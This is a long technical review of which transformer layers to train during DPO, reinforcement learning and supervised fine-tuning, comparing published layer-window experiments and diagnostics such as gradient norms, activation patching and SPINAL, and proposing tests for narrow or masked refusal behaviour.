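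*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) reports that safety training in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, worked better at layer 15 or 20 than at layer 5 or 10, or at all 26 layers. Features that separate safe from unsafe behaviour were clearest in layers 15 to 23 and weaker in the last two. These results support training a window of layers that starts a little past the middle, part of which would fall in the last quarter of the model.

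*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) compared three 16-layer windows in a 48-layer Qwen2.5 model during supervised safety training. The middle window, layers 17 to 32, gave the best balance of safety and reasoning. The "late" window, layers 25 to 40, did noticeably worse, but the label can mislead because this window shared half its layers with the middle one and left out the last eight.

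Some studies that search for the best layer don't test the late ones. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) used a variant of DPO to train vectors that are added to the residual stream at one layer. The search chose layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.1-70B, but the deepest layer it tested was 41, so the result isn't evidence that middle layers work better than late ones.

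### A procedure for choosing a window

The best depth depends on the model and the training recipe, so developers have to test to find it. The following procedure borrows from *Hierarchical Alignment* and tries to fix the weaknesses described above.

1. **Train all the layers first.** Use LoRA if full DPO is too expensive, tune the learning rate and β, and check that people or a judge model prefer the new answers to the old ones. If they don't, there is no gain for a window to recover. This happened with Qwen3-8B: all-layer DPO lowered the loss to 0.679, but judges saw no improvement, so the researchers drew no conclusion about depth.
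2. **Try four or five windows of equal size.** A quarter to a third of the blocks is reasonable, and one window should end at the last block. Add a matched control. Try at least three learning rates for each window with one seed, and widen the range if the best rate is at either end.
3. **Repeat the best setting for each window with three or more seeds.** Compare the held-out losses with 0.693 and with the all-layer loss. With only three seeds, a 95% interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average, so close results may well be ties.
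4. **Break ties in favour of the highest window.** The researchers chose the one nearest the middle, which makes their selected windows poor evidence that the middle is special. A higher window has a shorter backward pass. On Qwen, their rule treated blocks 10–18, 11–19 and 14–22 as roughly tied, and 14–22 would be the cheapest to train.
5. **Judge generated answers on new prompts.** Compare the chosen window, the late window, the all-layer run and the starting model, showing each pair in both orders. Include a few tests of skills outside the preference data, such as maths. In *Hierarchical Alignment*, about 1,000 prompts gave a margin of error of 5 percentage points with a judge model, while 120 prompts with three annotators each gave 12.

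The 77 controlled runs in *Hierarchical Alignment* took about 22 GPU-hours, excluding generation and judging. A search like this makes no sense for one small job because it takes far longer than a single run. It can be worthwhile for a developer who will train the same model many times on similar data, or who plans a much larger run and can search on a sample of the preference pairs.

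## Does the pattern hold for supervised and reinforcement learning?

In the DPO experiments, late layers usually learned less than the same number of earlier ones. Other kinds of training mostly show the same pattern, which suggests that preference pairs don't cause it. Middle layers also do best in supervised fine-tuning and in reinforcement learning on maths, code and simulated household tasks. However, nearly all of these experiments measure whether the model got something right, while people's preferences also depend on tone and format.

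### Supervised fine-tuning

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and four OLMo 2 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The study used these models because few other families release a version that has had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training.

The fine-tuned models differed most from the base models near the output. In the 32B model, CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of vectors have the same geometry, stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. Zhao and colleagues also did their own fine-tuning and measured how far the attention weights moved. In the 13B model, the change grew from about 0.05 in the early layers to more than 0.10 in the last.

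From this they argue that new information overwrites old information in the top layers, while the middle layers combine the two. The measurements only weakly support that, because changes from all the lower layers add up in the residual stream, so the final vectors could differ most even if training changed every layer equally.

Their test of forgetting doesn't fit the argument well either. They trained different parts of the 13B model and measured its perplexity (how badly it predicts text, so lower is better) on two sets of prompts. The scores were 14.54 and 13.60 after training middle layers, 14.65 and 13.72 after training the last fifth, and 14.70 and 13.76 after training all layers. If overwriting happened mainly in the last layers, training only those should have given the worst scores. It gave slightly better scores than training all layers, though the scores on each set differ by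 only about 1% at most.

The training results are stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues divided each model into fifths and added LoRA to some of them, keeping the number of trainable parameters roughly constant. Their method, Mid-Block Efficient Tuning, trains layers that lie between 20% and 80% of the way up the model. They compared it with standard LoRA in every layer.

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 7B model scored 37.5% when only its best middle segment was trained and 28% with the baseline. The abstract gives the gain as 10.2%, but these scores are 9.5 points apart. The best middle settings raised the 13B and 32B models' scores by 3 points, which could be chance on a test of 1,319 questions. Training only the last fifth of the 1B model gave 13.5%, against 19% for the baseline. Training only the first fifth also did worse than the baseline on the 13B and 32B models.

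A finer sweep trained one tenth of the 13B model at a time and measured accuracy on ToxiGen, a test of recognizing toxic statements. Accuracy rose from 45.0% for the first tenth to 47.7% for the fifth, then fell to 38.2% for the last. But ToxiGen is usually scored as a yes-or-no test, and if it was here, all of these results are worse than random guessing. The GSM8K scores are also questionable, because the 32B model's best result was lower than the 7B model's. The training may not have suited every model, so I wouldn't rely much on the exact sizes of the gaps.

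Training only selected layers also worked better in other supervised runs. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports gains of 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points over all-layer LoRA on commonsense questions. The last 40% of layers had lower importance scores. Weights also don't always change most in the top layers. *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed weights much more than GRPO did, especially in the middle layers.

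### Reinforcement learning, one layer at a time

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example by comparing its final number with the known solution. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared layers under this kind of training by training one at a time and freezing everything else. The experiments used seven Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and three related algorithms, GRPO, Dr. GRPO and GiGPO.

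They define the contribution of layer k as the fraction of the full improvement that training it alone recovers:

$$C(k) = \frac{S_k - S_{\text{base}}}{S_{\text{full}} - S_{\text{base}}}$$

S_base is the score before training, S_full the score after training every layer, and S_k the score after training only layer k. The DPO comparison of top and bottom blocks uses the same calculation for its "share of full gain".

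*单层RL超越全参数训练，跨任务跨模型跨算法全部验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易), uses Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers, as an example. Full GRPO raised the model's average maths score from 44.1% to 50.8%.

| Layers trained | Maths score | Gain | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 50.8% | 6.7 points | 1 |
| Layer 10 only | 51.8% | 7.7 points | 1.14 |
| Layer 24 only | 46.1% | 2.0 points | 0.28 |

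(The rounded scores give 1.15 and 0.30.) Layer 24 was the weakest in the model, and it is in the last quarter, which a late-layer run would train. In all seven models, the layers around 40 to 60% of the way up contributed the most, and those near either end contributed much less. Zhang and colleagues found that the layer rankings were strongly correlated across datasets, tasks, model families and algorithms.

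The learning rates were fairer than in the DPO comparison of top and bottom blocks. Zhang and colleagues tuned the rate for full training and used it for every single-layer run. This should favour the full run, which makes the success of single middle layers more impressive. In a separate check, other rates didn't change the ranking.

The claim that one layer can beat full training is less certain. In the example, it rests on a difference of 1 point, and the best of 28 runs usually scores well partly by luck. Luck is less likely to explain the 5.7-point difference between layers 10 and 24.

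The main gap for a developer who wants to train the last 8 blocks is that these per-layer contributions can't be summed to predict the combined effect. Training eight late layers together might recover much more than 28%, or hardly any more. In the DPO runs, training three top blocks instead of one helped on one benchmark but hardly at all on the other.

If a model learns poorly when only one late block is trained, the block's position is a more likely reason than its size. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, Ren (2026) matched full fine-tuning by setting fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and changing nothing else, in reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation. A single block of Llama 3 8B holds nearly 3% of the model's weights, so it probably has enough weights to train.

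### Large changes that bring little gain

Full reinforcement learning changes the top layers, but those changes may have little effect. *Learning to Foresee* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared full reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model, typically a stronger one, provides feedback on every token.

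To see which changes mattered, Cai and colleagues took the weight changes from a trained model and added them to the base model, a few consecutive layers at a time. Changes to the middle layers improved maths scores most, while changes to the bottom and top layers brought smaller gains. The pattern was similar for distillation and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning changed the bottom and top layers much more. When they scaled both sets of changes to the same overall size, distillation's changes improved reasoning more.

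This doesn't directly test late-layer training, because the top layers' changes developed alongside changes in lower layers and may depend on them. In the similar DPO test, the late third achieved more when trained alone.

Cai and colleagues also found that feed-forward changes generally mattered more than attention changes. The DPO experiments that moved a window through the model trained only the attention matrices, so they may have left the more useful part of each block untrained.

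### Which layers matter before post-training

The middle layers' advantage may come from how pretraining organizes the model. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* (Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tests four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, an instruction-tuned version, one distilled from a stronger model, and one trained with reinforcement learning. It removes one layer at a time by setting that layer's weights to zero.

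The critical layers for maths were 15 and 18 of 32 in Llama and 23 of 28 in Qwen, counting from 0. Removing one of them typically cut accuracy by 60 to 80%, and the same layers were critical in all four versions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer was critical, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30%.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning consistently updated the same regions of a given pretrained model's parameters. Together, these results suggest that a depth test on one model may not apply to another, but may remain useful when the developer changes the training data.

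A layer can be essential without being a good one to train. Qwen's layer 23 is in the last quarter of the model, so it seems to contradict the claim that late layers contribute little. But it may already work well, in which case training an earlier layer to improve its input could help more than changing layer 23 itself.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, give some support to this explanation. They trained small models with GRPO to play tic-tac-toe and examined how the models' internal features changed. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the clearest reorganization was around layer 12 of 28, where the stage of the game became much more prominent. But when they intervened on the model's activations, they located the choice of move in the late layers. The final decision can therefore occur in late layers even when the main change from training occurs in earlier ones. This evidence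 comes from only one small model and one simple game.

### Do these results apply to preferences?

Results from reinforcement learning with a maths checker may not apply to preference alignment, because the checker rewards a correct answer, which may take many steps to compute. A preference for short paragraphs or a friendly tone should need much less computation, so late layers may be able to learn it.

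*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) includes an experiment that separates format from computation quite cleanly. The model, Ouro-1.4B, is a looped transformer, which runs the text through the same layers several times before answering. The researchers added a LoRA correction at one layer and measured how many lines of a multi-step problem the model could handle. With the correction active only in the last of four loops, the results were:

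| Layer with the correction | Lines handled |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 |
| Layer 6 | 21.6 |
| Layer 20 | 2.6 |

With the layer-20 correction, the model learned the answer format but got almost no help in solving the problem. But when the correction was active in every loop, the model could handle at least 24 lines, because the next loop carried the correction's effect through the middle layers. An ordinary chat model gets a limited version of this second pass through the middle layers when it writes out its reasoning.

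Maths and format are not fully separate, however, because a "correctness" reward can also reinforce format. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that short runs on maths problems mostly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks, newlines and the boundaries between reasoning steps. The main improvement was that answers became easier to extract. If format made up much of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' runs, middle layers must have been better at learning format too.

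Learning the answer format can't explain every gain. When Nagar and Tan forced untrained models to use the required format, the models chose the best tic-tac-toe move only 0.4 to 8.0% of the time. After GRPO, they chose it 27 to 76% of the time.

One result for an alignment behaviour also favours late layers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested a way to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by training on the model's attention patterns. The method worked best when the loss was measured only in the last quarter of the layers, but the weights in earlier layers could still change. This suggests that late layers carry a useful training signal, but it doesn't show that they are the best layers to update.

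### An experiment that would decide it

A good test would vary what the training rewards separately from the algorithm. A researcher could take one chat model and build two kinds of preference pairs from the same set of maths problems. In the style pairs, both answers would contain the same correct solution, but only the preferred one would have the desired tone and layout. In the correctness pairs, both answers would have the same tone and layout, but only the preferred one would be correct.

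The researcher would run DPO on the correctness set and the style set, then repeat both tasks with GRPO, using an answer checker to score correctness and a judge model to score style. Each of the four combinations of task and method needs a run that trains all layers, one that trains a late quarter of them, one that trains a middle quarter, and a matched control. Each run should train whole blocks, or use LoRA in both the attention and feed-forward parts, and have its own learning-rate search. The researcher would then measure how much of the gain from training all layers each of the other runs achieves on new prompts.

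| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The late quarter does well on style and poorly on correctness with both algorithms | The maths results say little about preferences for tone and format. |
| The late quarter does poorly on all four | Late layers are weak at learning more generally. |
| The late quarter does poorly with DPO but well with GRPO | The weakness comes from DPO or its settings. |

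A fifth set of runs on ordinary preference pairs would show whether real preference data behaves more like the style task or the correctness task.

We can't answer this from Havrilla and colleagues' late-layer runs because they had no full update for comparison. I guess that training only the late layers would work better for style than for correctness, but still not as well as training the middle layers, since Ferrao and colleagues' adapter learned style mostly there.

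## Choosing layers from measurements

The window search in *Hierarchical Alignment* took 77 training runs. A measurement that picked the right layers from a single run would take much less compute, and researchers have proposed several. Some score the weight changes from a training run, some copy activations from one run into another, and some compare the geometry of the activations before and after training. The layers they select range from the middle of the model to its last few blocks, largely because they measure different things.

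### Learning which changes to keep

Shi and colleagues developed ILA, which learns how much of an update the model needs. Its "layers" are single weight matrices. Llama 2-7B has 225 of them: seven in each of its 32 blocks and one more, presumably the output head. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune every matrix with LoRA until the loss levels off. The change to matrix i is Δθᵢ.
2. Freeze the original weights and the changes, and give each matrix a score sᵢ.
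3. Run the model with each change scaled by its score, and train only the scores to lower the loss.
4. Rank the matrices by score.

In step 3, the weights are

$$\theta_i^{\text{mask}} = \theta_i^{0} + \sigma(s_i)\,\Delta\theta_i$$

where θᵢ⁰ is the original matrix and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, so each change is multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. A score that pushes this number towards 0 means the model can do without the change.

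Learning the scores took 11 minutes. The first step takes longer but doesn't need a complete run, because the ranking after 25% of training was already close to the final one.

Shi and colleagues ran ILA on three supervised datasets and called the top 75% of matrices important. To compare two datasets, they divided the number of matrices important in both by the number important in either. The scores were between 0.89 and 0.93, which they describe as nearly 90% overlap. This agreement is strong, even though two random sets of this size would score 0.60. At 0.90, two sets of 169 matrices have about 160 in common, compared with 127 by chance. Changing the dataset altered the ranking barely more than changing the random seed, which gave scores of 0.91 to 0.92. But the score between Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B was only 0.70, so a ranking from one model is a poor guide to another.

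The claim that training 10 to 30% of the matrices works nearly as well as training all of them rests on results from Mistral-7B. The model scored 4.68 on MT-Bench with LoRA on all matrices, and 4.39, 4.53 and 4.75 with LoRA on only the top-ranked 10, 20 and 30%. But the comparison has no score for the model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the gain from training all the matrices each smaller run recovered. It also has no run on a random 30%, which might have done nearly as well.

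A separate test on Llama 2-7B does include such controls. Each row after the first reports a run that froze the same number of matrices and trained the rest with LoRA. GPT-4o scored the answers.

| Frozen matrices | Vicuna | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.78 | 3.98 |
| Lowest-ranked by ILA | 5.90 | 4.15 |
| Random, two draws | 5.72 and 5.62 | 3.96 and 3.89 |
| Nearest the input | 5.58 | 3.71 |
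| Nearest the output | 5.65 | 3.99 |

ILA's selection gave the best results, and freezing the matrices nearest the input gave the worst. This is mild evidence against training only the late layers, though the differences are small and the data is supervised.

ILA has two drawbacks for choosing a window of layers. If two matrices learn the same correction, the model can work without either one, so both may get low scores even though the model needs one of them. The top-ranked matrices can also be scattered through the model, and training even one near the bottom removes most of the compute saving.

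### Gradient size

A score that takes less compute is the gradient norm, the overall size of a layer's gradient. *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction* (2025) trains only the layers whose gradient norm is above a threshold. The rationale is that a large gradient leads to large weight updates that lower the loss quickly, and may carry more information about the task. The first reason is weak with Adam, because the size of its steps hardly depends on the scale of the gradient.

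The choice of layers also depends on what "important" means. *ADEPT* (2025) scores a layer by how much the model's performance drops when the layer's weights are set to zero, and finds that the most important layers are mostly in the lower part of the network. It treats this as a reason to add new layers in the deeper part. A developer who trained the layers with the highest scores would instead train mostly lower layers.

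In *When Gradient Importance Lies*, Sawant (2026) tested gradient norms in reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school maths with GRPO and rank-32 LoRA in all 28 layers, and recording each layer's share of the total gradient. The split was close to even, with the 30% of layers with the largest gradients having only 35.7% of the total. It slightly favoured the middle layers. The ten middle layers had 43.0%, compared with 35.7% under an even split, and the last nine had 27.2%, compared with 32.1%.

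Sawant then gave layers with larger gradients higher ranks, keeping the total number of parameters fixed:

| Ranks | Accuracy on 200 test problems |
|---|---|
| No training | 66.0% |
| 32 in every layer | 74.5% |
| In proportion to gradient (20 to 40) | 70.0% |
| Assigned at random (16 to 48) | 67.5% |

The gap between equal and proportional ranks is nine problems, with one run each and overlapping confidence intervals. This is weak evidence that following the gradient does harm, but it doesn't show a benefit. All the runs earned nearly the same reward during training, so a developer who looked only at the training curves would have missed the difference.

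A layer's gradient share also depended on the rank it received. In the random run, one layer got rank 48 and its share rose from 3.09% to 4.21%, while another got rank 16 and its share fell from 3.93% to 2.85%. Sawant concludes that rank determines apparent importance. Part of the effect arises because a rank-48 correction has three times as many parameters as a rank-16 one, and their gradients add up. Sawant found the same effect among matrices of equal size, but parameter count still affects that comparison because the corrections to those matrices differ in size. Gradient shares are therefore only comparable between layers of the same rank.

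Sawant contrasts the flat profile with supervised training, where the top 30% of layers supposedly have over 80% of the gradient, and credits that figure to Shi and colleagues. But their method, ILA, scores masks, not gradients. Without a supervised run on the same model, it's unclear whether reinforcement learning has a flatter profile.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching copies internal activations from one run of a model into another run to see which ones change the output. It tests cause and effect more directly than a gradient norm does, but the results depend heavily on the experimental setup.

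Suppose a researcher runs a base model and its tuned version on the same text and, after block 8 of 16, replaces the base model's residual stream at every position with the tuned model's. The base model's remaining blocks then run on the tuned model's vectors, so the result is a hybrid with tuned blocks 1 to 8 and base blocks 9 to 16. If the replacement comes after block 16 instead, only the base model's final normalization and head remain. If those are the same in both models, the output is exactly the tuned model's, so a plot of the effect of the replacement at each depth must end at the full difference between the two models.

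*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) applies this kind of patching to Llama-3.2-1B and its Instruct version, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Chaudhury measured the change in the base model's log-probability margin between the two answers, and reports large effects in the middle layers and little effect in the early and late ones.

If the patch replaced the whole residual stream, the small effect after the last block means that the two models have similar margins on these pairs. The much larger effect in the middle exceeds the difference between the models, so it can't measure how much of the alignment those layers hold. The patched model may behave unlike either original, because the base model's upper blocks were never trained on the tuned model's vectors.

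The more specific claim about layer 8 (the ninth of 16, counting from 0) comes from a regression. Chaudhury measured the distance between the two models' activations at each layer and used LASSO, a method that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the patching effect from those distances. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient, and it was negative (−0.18), meaning that a larger difference at that layer went with a smaller gain. Distances at neighbouring layers also tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several similar predictors almost arbitrarily. The regression is therefore weak evidence for a single preference layer, especially with only 80 examples.

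In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead found that patching between harmful and harmless prompts affected refusal most in the late layers. They patched within Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning each model to refuse harmful requests. The result held for all three models and all three training methods: ordinary supervised training, supervised training with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model.

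The two experiments ask different questions:

| | Chaudhury | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Donor and recipient | Two models reading the same text | One model reading two different prompts |
| What the effect shows | Where the models' differences affect their preferences | Where the model's response depends on the prompt |
| Score | Margin between two whole answers | Margin between a refusal token and a compliance token |
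| Scale | Raw log-probability | 1 means the patch fully reproduces the donor's behaviour |

The scores also depend on which positions are patched. When both runs use the same model, replacing the residual stream at every position reproduces the donor's run at any depth, so the curve is flat at 1. Nguyen and colleagues' curves vary with depth, so their patch presumably covered only some positions. If it included the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the first token of its answer, the score after the last block has to be 1, and the method guarantees a late peak. The point where the curve starts to rise is more useful. In Llama, this was after layer 12 of 32 for supervised training and ORPO.

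Patching the output of a single attention head or feed-forward part avoids this built-in peak, because it leaves the rest of the residual stream in place. Nguyen and colleagues also patched single components and found, for example, that the feed-forward part of layer 31 had an effect of 0.90 in Llama trained with written reasoning. But they searched only the five layers with the largest whole-layer effects, so they could have missed an important component in the middle layers.

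Their steering results are more helpful for choosing where to intervene. They added a refusal direction to the residual stream either where the direction was largest relative to the activations or where patching had the largest effect. In the models with ordinary supervised training, steering helped at the first location but did little at the second, so the layer with the strongest patching effect was not the best place to change the behaviour.

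Removing components gives different results again. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) removed each of the 32 attention layers in Llama-3-8B in turn and measured how the model's preference for a target answer changed. DPO altered these effects by 1.00 margin units on average, and in 8 layers the average effect changed sign. A layer's effect can change without any change to its own weights, because it receives different vectors from the layers below, so these results don't show that DPO reorganized the whole model.

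### SPINAL and GRAFT

The strongest-sounding case for the late layers comes from SPINAL, a diagnostic that Das, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-law and Preference Integration in Neural Alignment Layers*, tested on five model families. They report that DPO's effect concentrates in the final blocks, typically layers 21 to 30. SPINAL combines several measurements:

- The spectral exponent describes how quickly the singular values of a layer's activations fall off, which indicates whether a few directions dominate.
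- The belief-transport length converts the vectors at adjacent layers into token probabilities with the model's own unembedding matrix, then measures how far apart the two distributions are.
- The coherence term measures how smoothly those two quantities change from layer to layer.
- The gradient share is the part of the total squared gradient that falls in the last ten blocks during DPO.

After DPO, the exponent rises in the last ten blocks and the predictions change less from one layer to the next. Those ten blocks account for 56 to 64% of the gradient, compared with about 33% if it were split evenly over all 30 blocks.

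Squaring the gradients makes them look more concentrated than they would on Sawant's measure. If the last 10 of 30 blocks had gradients 1.73 times as large as the others, they would have 60% of the squared total but 46% of the plain total. SPINAL's main score also counts only the last ten blocks, so a larger change elsewhere wouldn't show up in it.

The numbers are also inconsistent. The abstract defines the exponent so that a higher value means a steeper fall-off, but the formula gives a higher value when the fall-off is flatter. A rise could therefore mean the opposite of what Das and colleagues say. The reported score for Phi-2 is 0.779, but its reported components add up to about 0.44 with the stated weights. These problems don't rule out a large change in the late layers, but they make the score hard to rely on.

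Das and colleagues say that SPINAL isn't causal proof, and they distinguish where a model expresses alignment from where it learns it. As a test, they suggest training with updates confined to the final blocks or excluded from them. The DPO experiments on different windows of layers are close to that test, and the late layers mostly did worse in them.

Studies of two related Llama models also suggest different layers to train. Das and colleagues found that the exponent changed most in the late blocks between the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B. But Zhu and colleagues got only limited gains from training the top layers of Llama-3.1-8B and substantial gains from training the bottom layers.

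Other geometric measures don't always point to the end of the model. *MENTIS* (2026) measures how sharply a model's representation turns between layers. If v_ℓ is the vector at layer ℓ, the turning angle is

$$\omega_\ell = \arccos\left(\frac{v_\ell \cdot v_{\ell+1}}{\lVert v_\ell\rVert\,\lVert v_{\ell+1}\rVert}\right)$$

which is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. MENTIS adds up these angles over all layers and compares the totals before and after preference training.

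*GRAFT* applies related measures of turning to four pairs of instruction-tuned models and their preference-aligned versions. It finds that alignment concentrates at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29–30, depending on the model. *GRAFT* presents these layers as targets for patching experiments, so they are hypotheses about where alignment acts.

Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a layer's activations, show where a model's preferences are easiest to read. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) probed three models trained with six algorithms and found preferences easiest to separate in the early-middle or middle-late layers. But DPO made preferences harder to separate in two of the three models. Training can apparently change a model's behavior without making its preferences easier to read, so the layer where a probe works best isn't necessarily the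 one that learned most.

### Small changes in nearly every matrix

Another approach is to compare the weights before and after training. In 2025, Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a model's weights, but that these are spread over nearly all of its matrices. A sparse update therefore isn't necessarily confined to a few layers, and its sparsity is no reason to freeze whole blocks.

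*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why DPO's updates are sparse, using a linear approximation of the network. DPO's gradient is the gradient for the preferred answer minus the gradient for the rejected one. If both answers begin with the same ten tokens, their contributions cancel exactly in every matrix of the model. Contributions from similar wording later in the answers can partly cancel. The theory also predicts that a small subset of the preference pairs determines most of the final update. Neither effect depends on depth, which fits changes that are sparse but spread across the layers.

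The amount of sparsity also depends on the number format. In the 16-bit format most developers use, a weight that moves by less than about 0.2% will usually look unchanged. Together, many such movements could still noticeably change the output.

### The same visible change, opposite answers

A two-layer model with one weight per layer shows why these measurements can mislead. The input is 1 for a forbidden request. The lower layer multiplies it by a, the upper layer multiplies the result by b, and the output ab is a refusal score. The score starts at 0.1, and training should raise it to 1.

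In model A, a = 0.01 and b = 10. In model B, the weights are the other way round. Now train both layers with an optimizer that, like Adam, moves each weight by about the same amount per step. In either model, both weights have to rise by about 0.089, since 0.099 × 10.089 ≈ 1. Here is what each measurement would find, with the lower layer first and the upper layer second:

| Measurement | Model A | Model B |
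|---|---|---|
| Change in weight | 0.089, 0.089 | 0.089, 0.089 |
| Change in the layer's output | 0.089, 0.9 | 0.089, 0.9 |
| Gain recovered by patching after the layer | 99%, 100% | 0.1%, 100% |
| Gradient of the output at the start | 10, 0.01 | 0.01, 10 |
| Change needed if only this layer trains | 0.09, 90 | 90, 0.09 |

The upper layer is the right choice in model B but not in model A, even though the changes in weights and activations are the same in both models. In both, the activations change ten times as much after the upper layer as after the lower one, so choosing the layer with the largest activation change would select the upper layer. But in model A, training the upper layer alone would take a thousand times as large a change as training the lower one alone. At 0.001 per step, that would take 90,000 steps instead of 90.

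Model A's lower layer makes a small change, and the upper layer multiplies it by ten. Something similar can happen in a transformer, where each block processes what the earlier blocks have added and can amplify a difference. Full training can therefore produce the largest visible difference near the output even when updating only the lower blocks would work better.

Patching distinguishes the two models if one looks at where recovery happens rather than at its peak. Recovery reaches 99% after the lower layer in model A, but only after the upper layer in model B. The starting gradient also identifies the right layer here, partly because each layer has only one weight and there is only one request to learn. Dividing each activation change by the activation's starting value would also work in this example. In a real model, though, most of the residual stream carries information unrelated to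 the preference, so a large relative change may have nothing to do with the preference.

### What one full run can tell a developer

A developer who already has a fully trained DPO model can test the late layers without further training. For a 32-block model, the developer combines the embeddings and blocks 1 to 24 from the reference model with blocks 25 to 32 from the trained one. The final normalization and the head should also come from the reference model if the planned run would freeze them. The developer then measures the preference loss on held-out pairs.

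The hybrid's result is a lower bound on what late-layer training could achieve, because such training could in principle reach the same weights. If the hybrid keeps 80% of the gain, late-layer training is clearly worth trying. A low figure is much less informative, because late layers can achieve more when trained alone, as they did in *Hierarchical Alignment*.

Training can also fall short of the floor, as it did for the early third of Qwen's layers in the same experiment. The removal test used only one seed, so the shortfall could be noise. If it's real, the training settings kept those layers from learning as much as they could have.

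The opposite hybrid, with trained blocks 1 to 24 and original blocks 25 to 32, is also worth testing. If it keeps nearly all of the gain, the changes in the late blocks added little, even if they look large on a plot. Evaluating the two hybrids requires only forward passes, so it takes little compute to decide whether to run a separate learning-rate search for the late window.

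## Testing for unchanged and brittle behaviour

Most of the comparisons so far score a run by its loss on held-out preference pairs. Those pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so a good loss on them doesn't show how the model behaves elsewhere. Suppose the chemicals supplier trains the last 8 of 32 blocks, and the model now declines every forbidden order in the held-out set. It could still go wrong in three ways:

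- Narrow learning: the model declines orders that resemble the training data but fills the same orders when a customer words them differently or places them later in a conversation.
- Masking: the lower blocks still do everything they did before, and the trained blocks only cancel the result, so the old behaviour can come back.
- Side effects: something the pairs never covered changes, such as how well the model calculates shipping costs.

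All three also happen when every layer is trained. Testing a late-layer run therefore requires comparing it with an all-layer run on the same data and with a matched control.

### Narrow learning

DPO rewards any difference that separates the preferred answers from the rejected ones. If every forbidden request in the training pairs is the first message of a conversation, the loss doesn't penalise the model for complying with one in the third message. Freezing the lower blocks can make this problem worse if they don't supply the features that a more general rule needs.

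The best-documented case comes from the other end of the network. Zhu and colleagues trained the block they had added at the bottom of Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, which has only single-turn conversations. They then scored its first and second answers on MT-Bench:

| Model | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.43 | 7.01 |
| Full DPO | 8.21 | 7.80 |
| Added block | 8.21 | 6.70 |
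| Added block, effect doubled | 8.51 | 5.58 |

The added block matched full DPO exactly on first answers, so a developer who tested only single questions would have seen no problem. The drop in the second-answer score from 7.01 to 6.70 could be chance, since MT-Bench has only 80 conversations. The 1.1-point gap to full DPO is less likely to be chance, and the second-answer score kept falling as Zhu and colleagues strengthened the block's effect. Full DPO used the same single-turn data, so the data alone can't explain the gap. On the other three models, however, the added block raised the second-answer score above its starting point. Since this block was at the bottom of the model, narrow learning is a risk for early layers too.

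In one example of the failure, the model correctly solved a puzzle about five parked cars. The user then asked for the car colours in order from last to first, and the model ignored the puzzle and ranked colours by popularity, starting with black. When the user added a reminder to go by the passage, the model gave the right order, so it could still use the earlier turn but had stopped doing so by default.

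Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline in second answers to the single-turn data. With an extra epoch of supervised fine-tuning on multi-turn chats, the decline disappeared, and the model scored 7.20 on second answers before DPO and 7.39 after. Using the block for the first answer and switching it off for the second gave 7.61. Switching an update off is a useful test in general, because if the problem goes away, the update caused it and the frozen model still has the ability.

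Refusals may also depend on shortcuts. Capital One's *Alignment-weighted DPO* switched off neurons critical for reasoning in a model, which then reasoned much worse but refused harmful requests about as well as before. The paper suggests that models reject such requests without working out why they are harmful, which would make refusals easy to get around by rewording. That is plausible, but models might instead use other neurons to recognize harm.

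A test for narrow learning should keep the meaning of a request fixed and change one thing at a time: its wording, its language, its place in the conversation, or the amount of text before it. The test should also include harmless requests that resemble the forbidden ones, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

### Masking

A model can stop producing something without losing the ability to produce it. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this by running DPO on GPT-2 medium with pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

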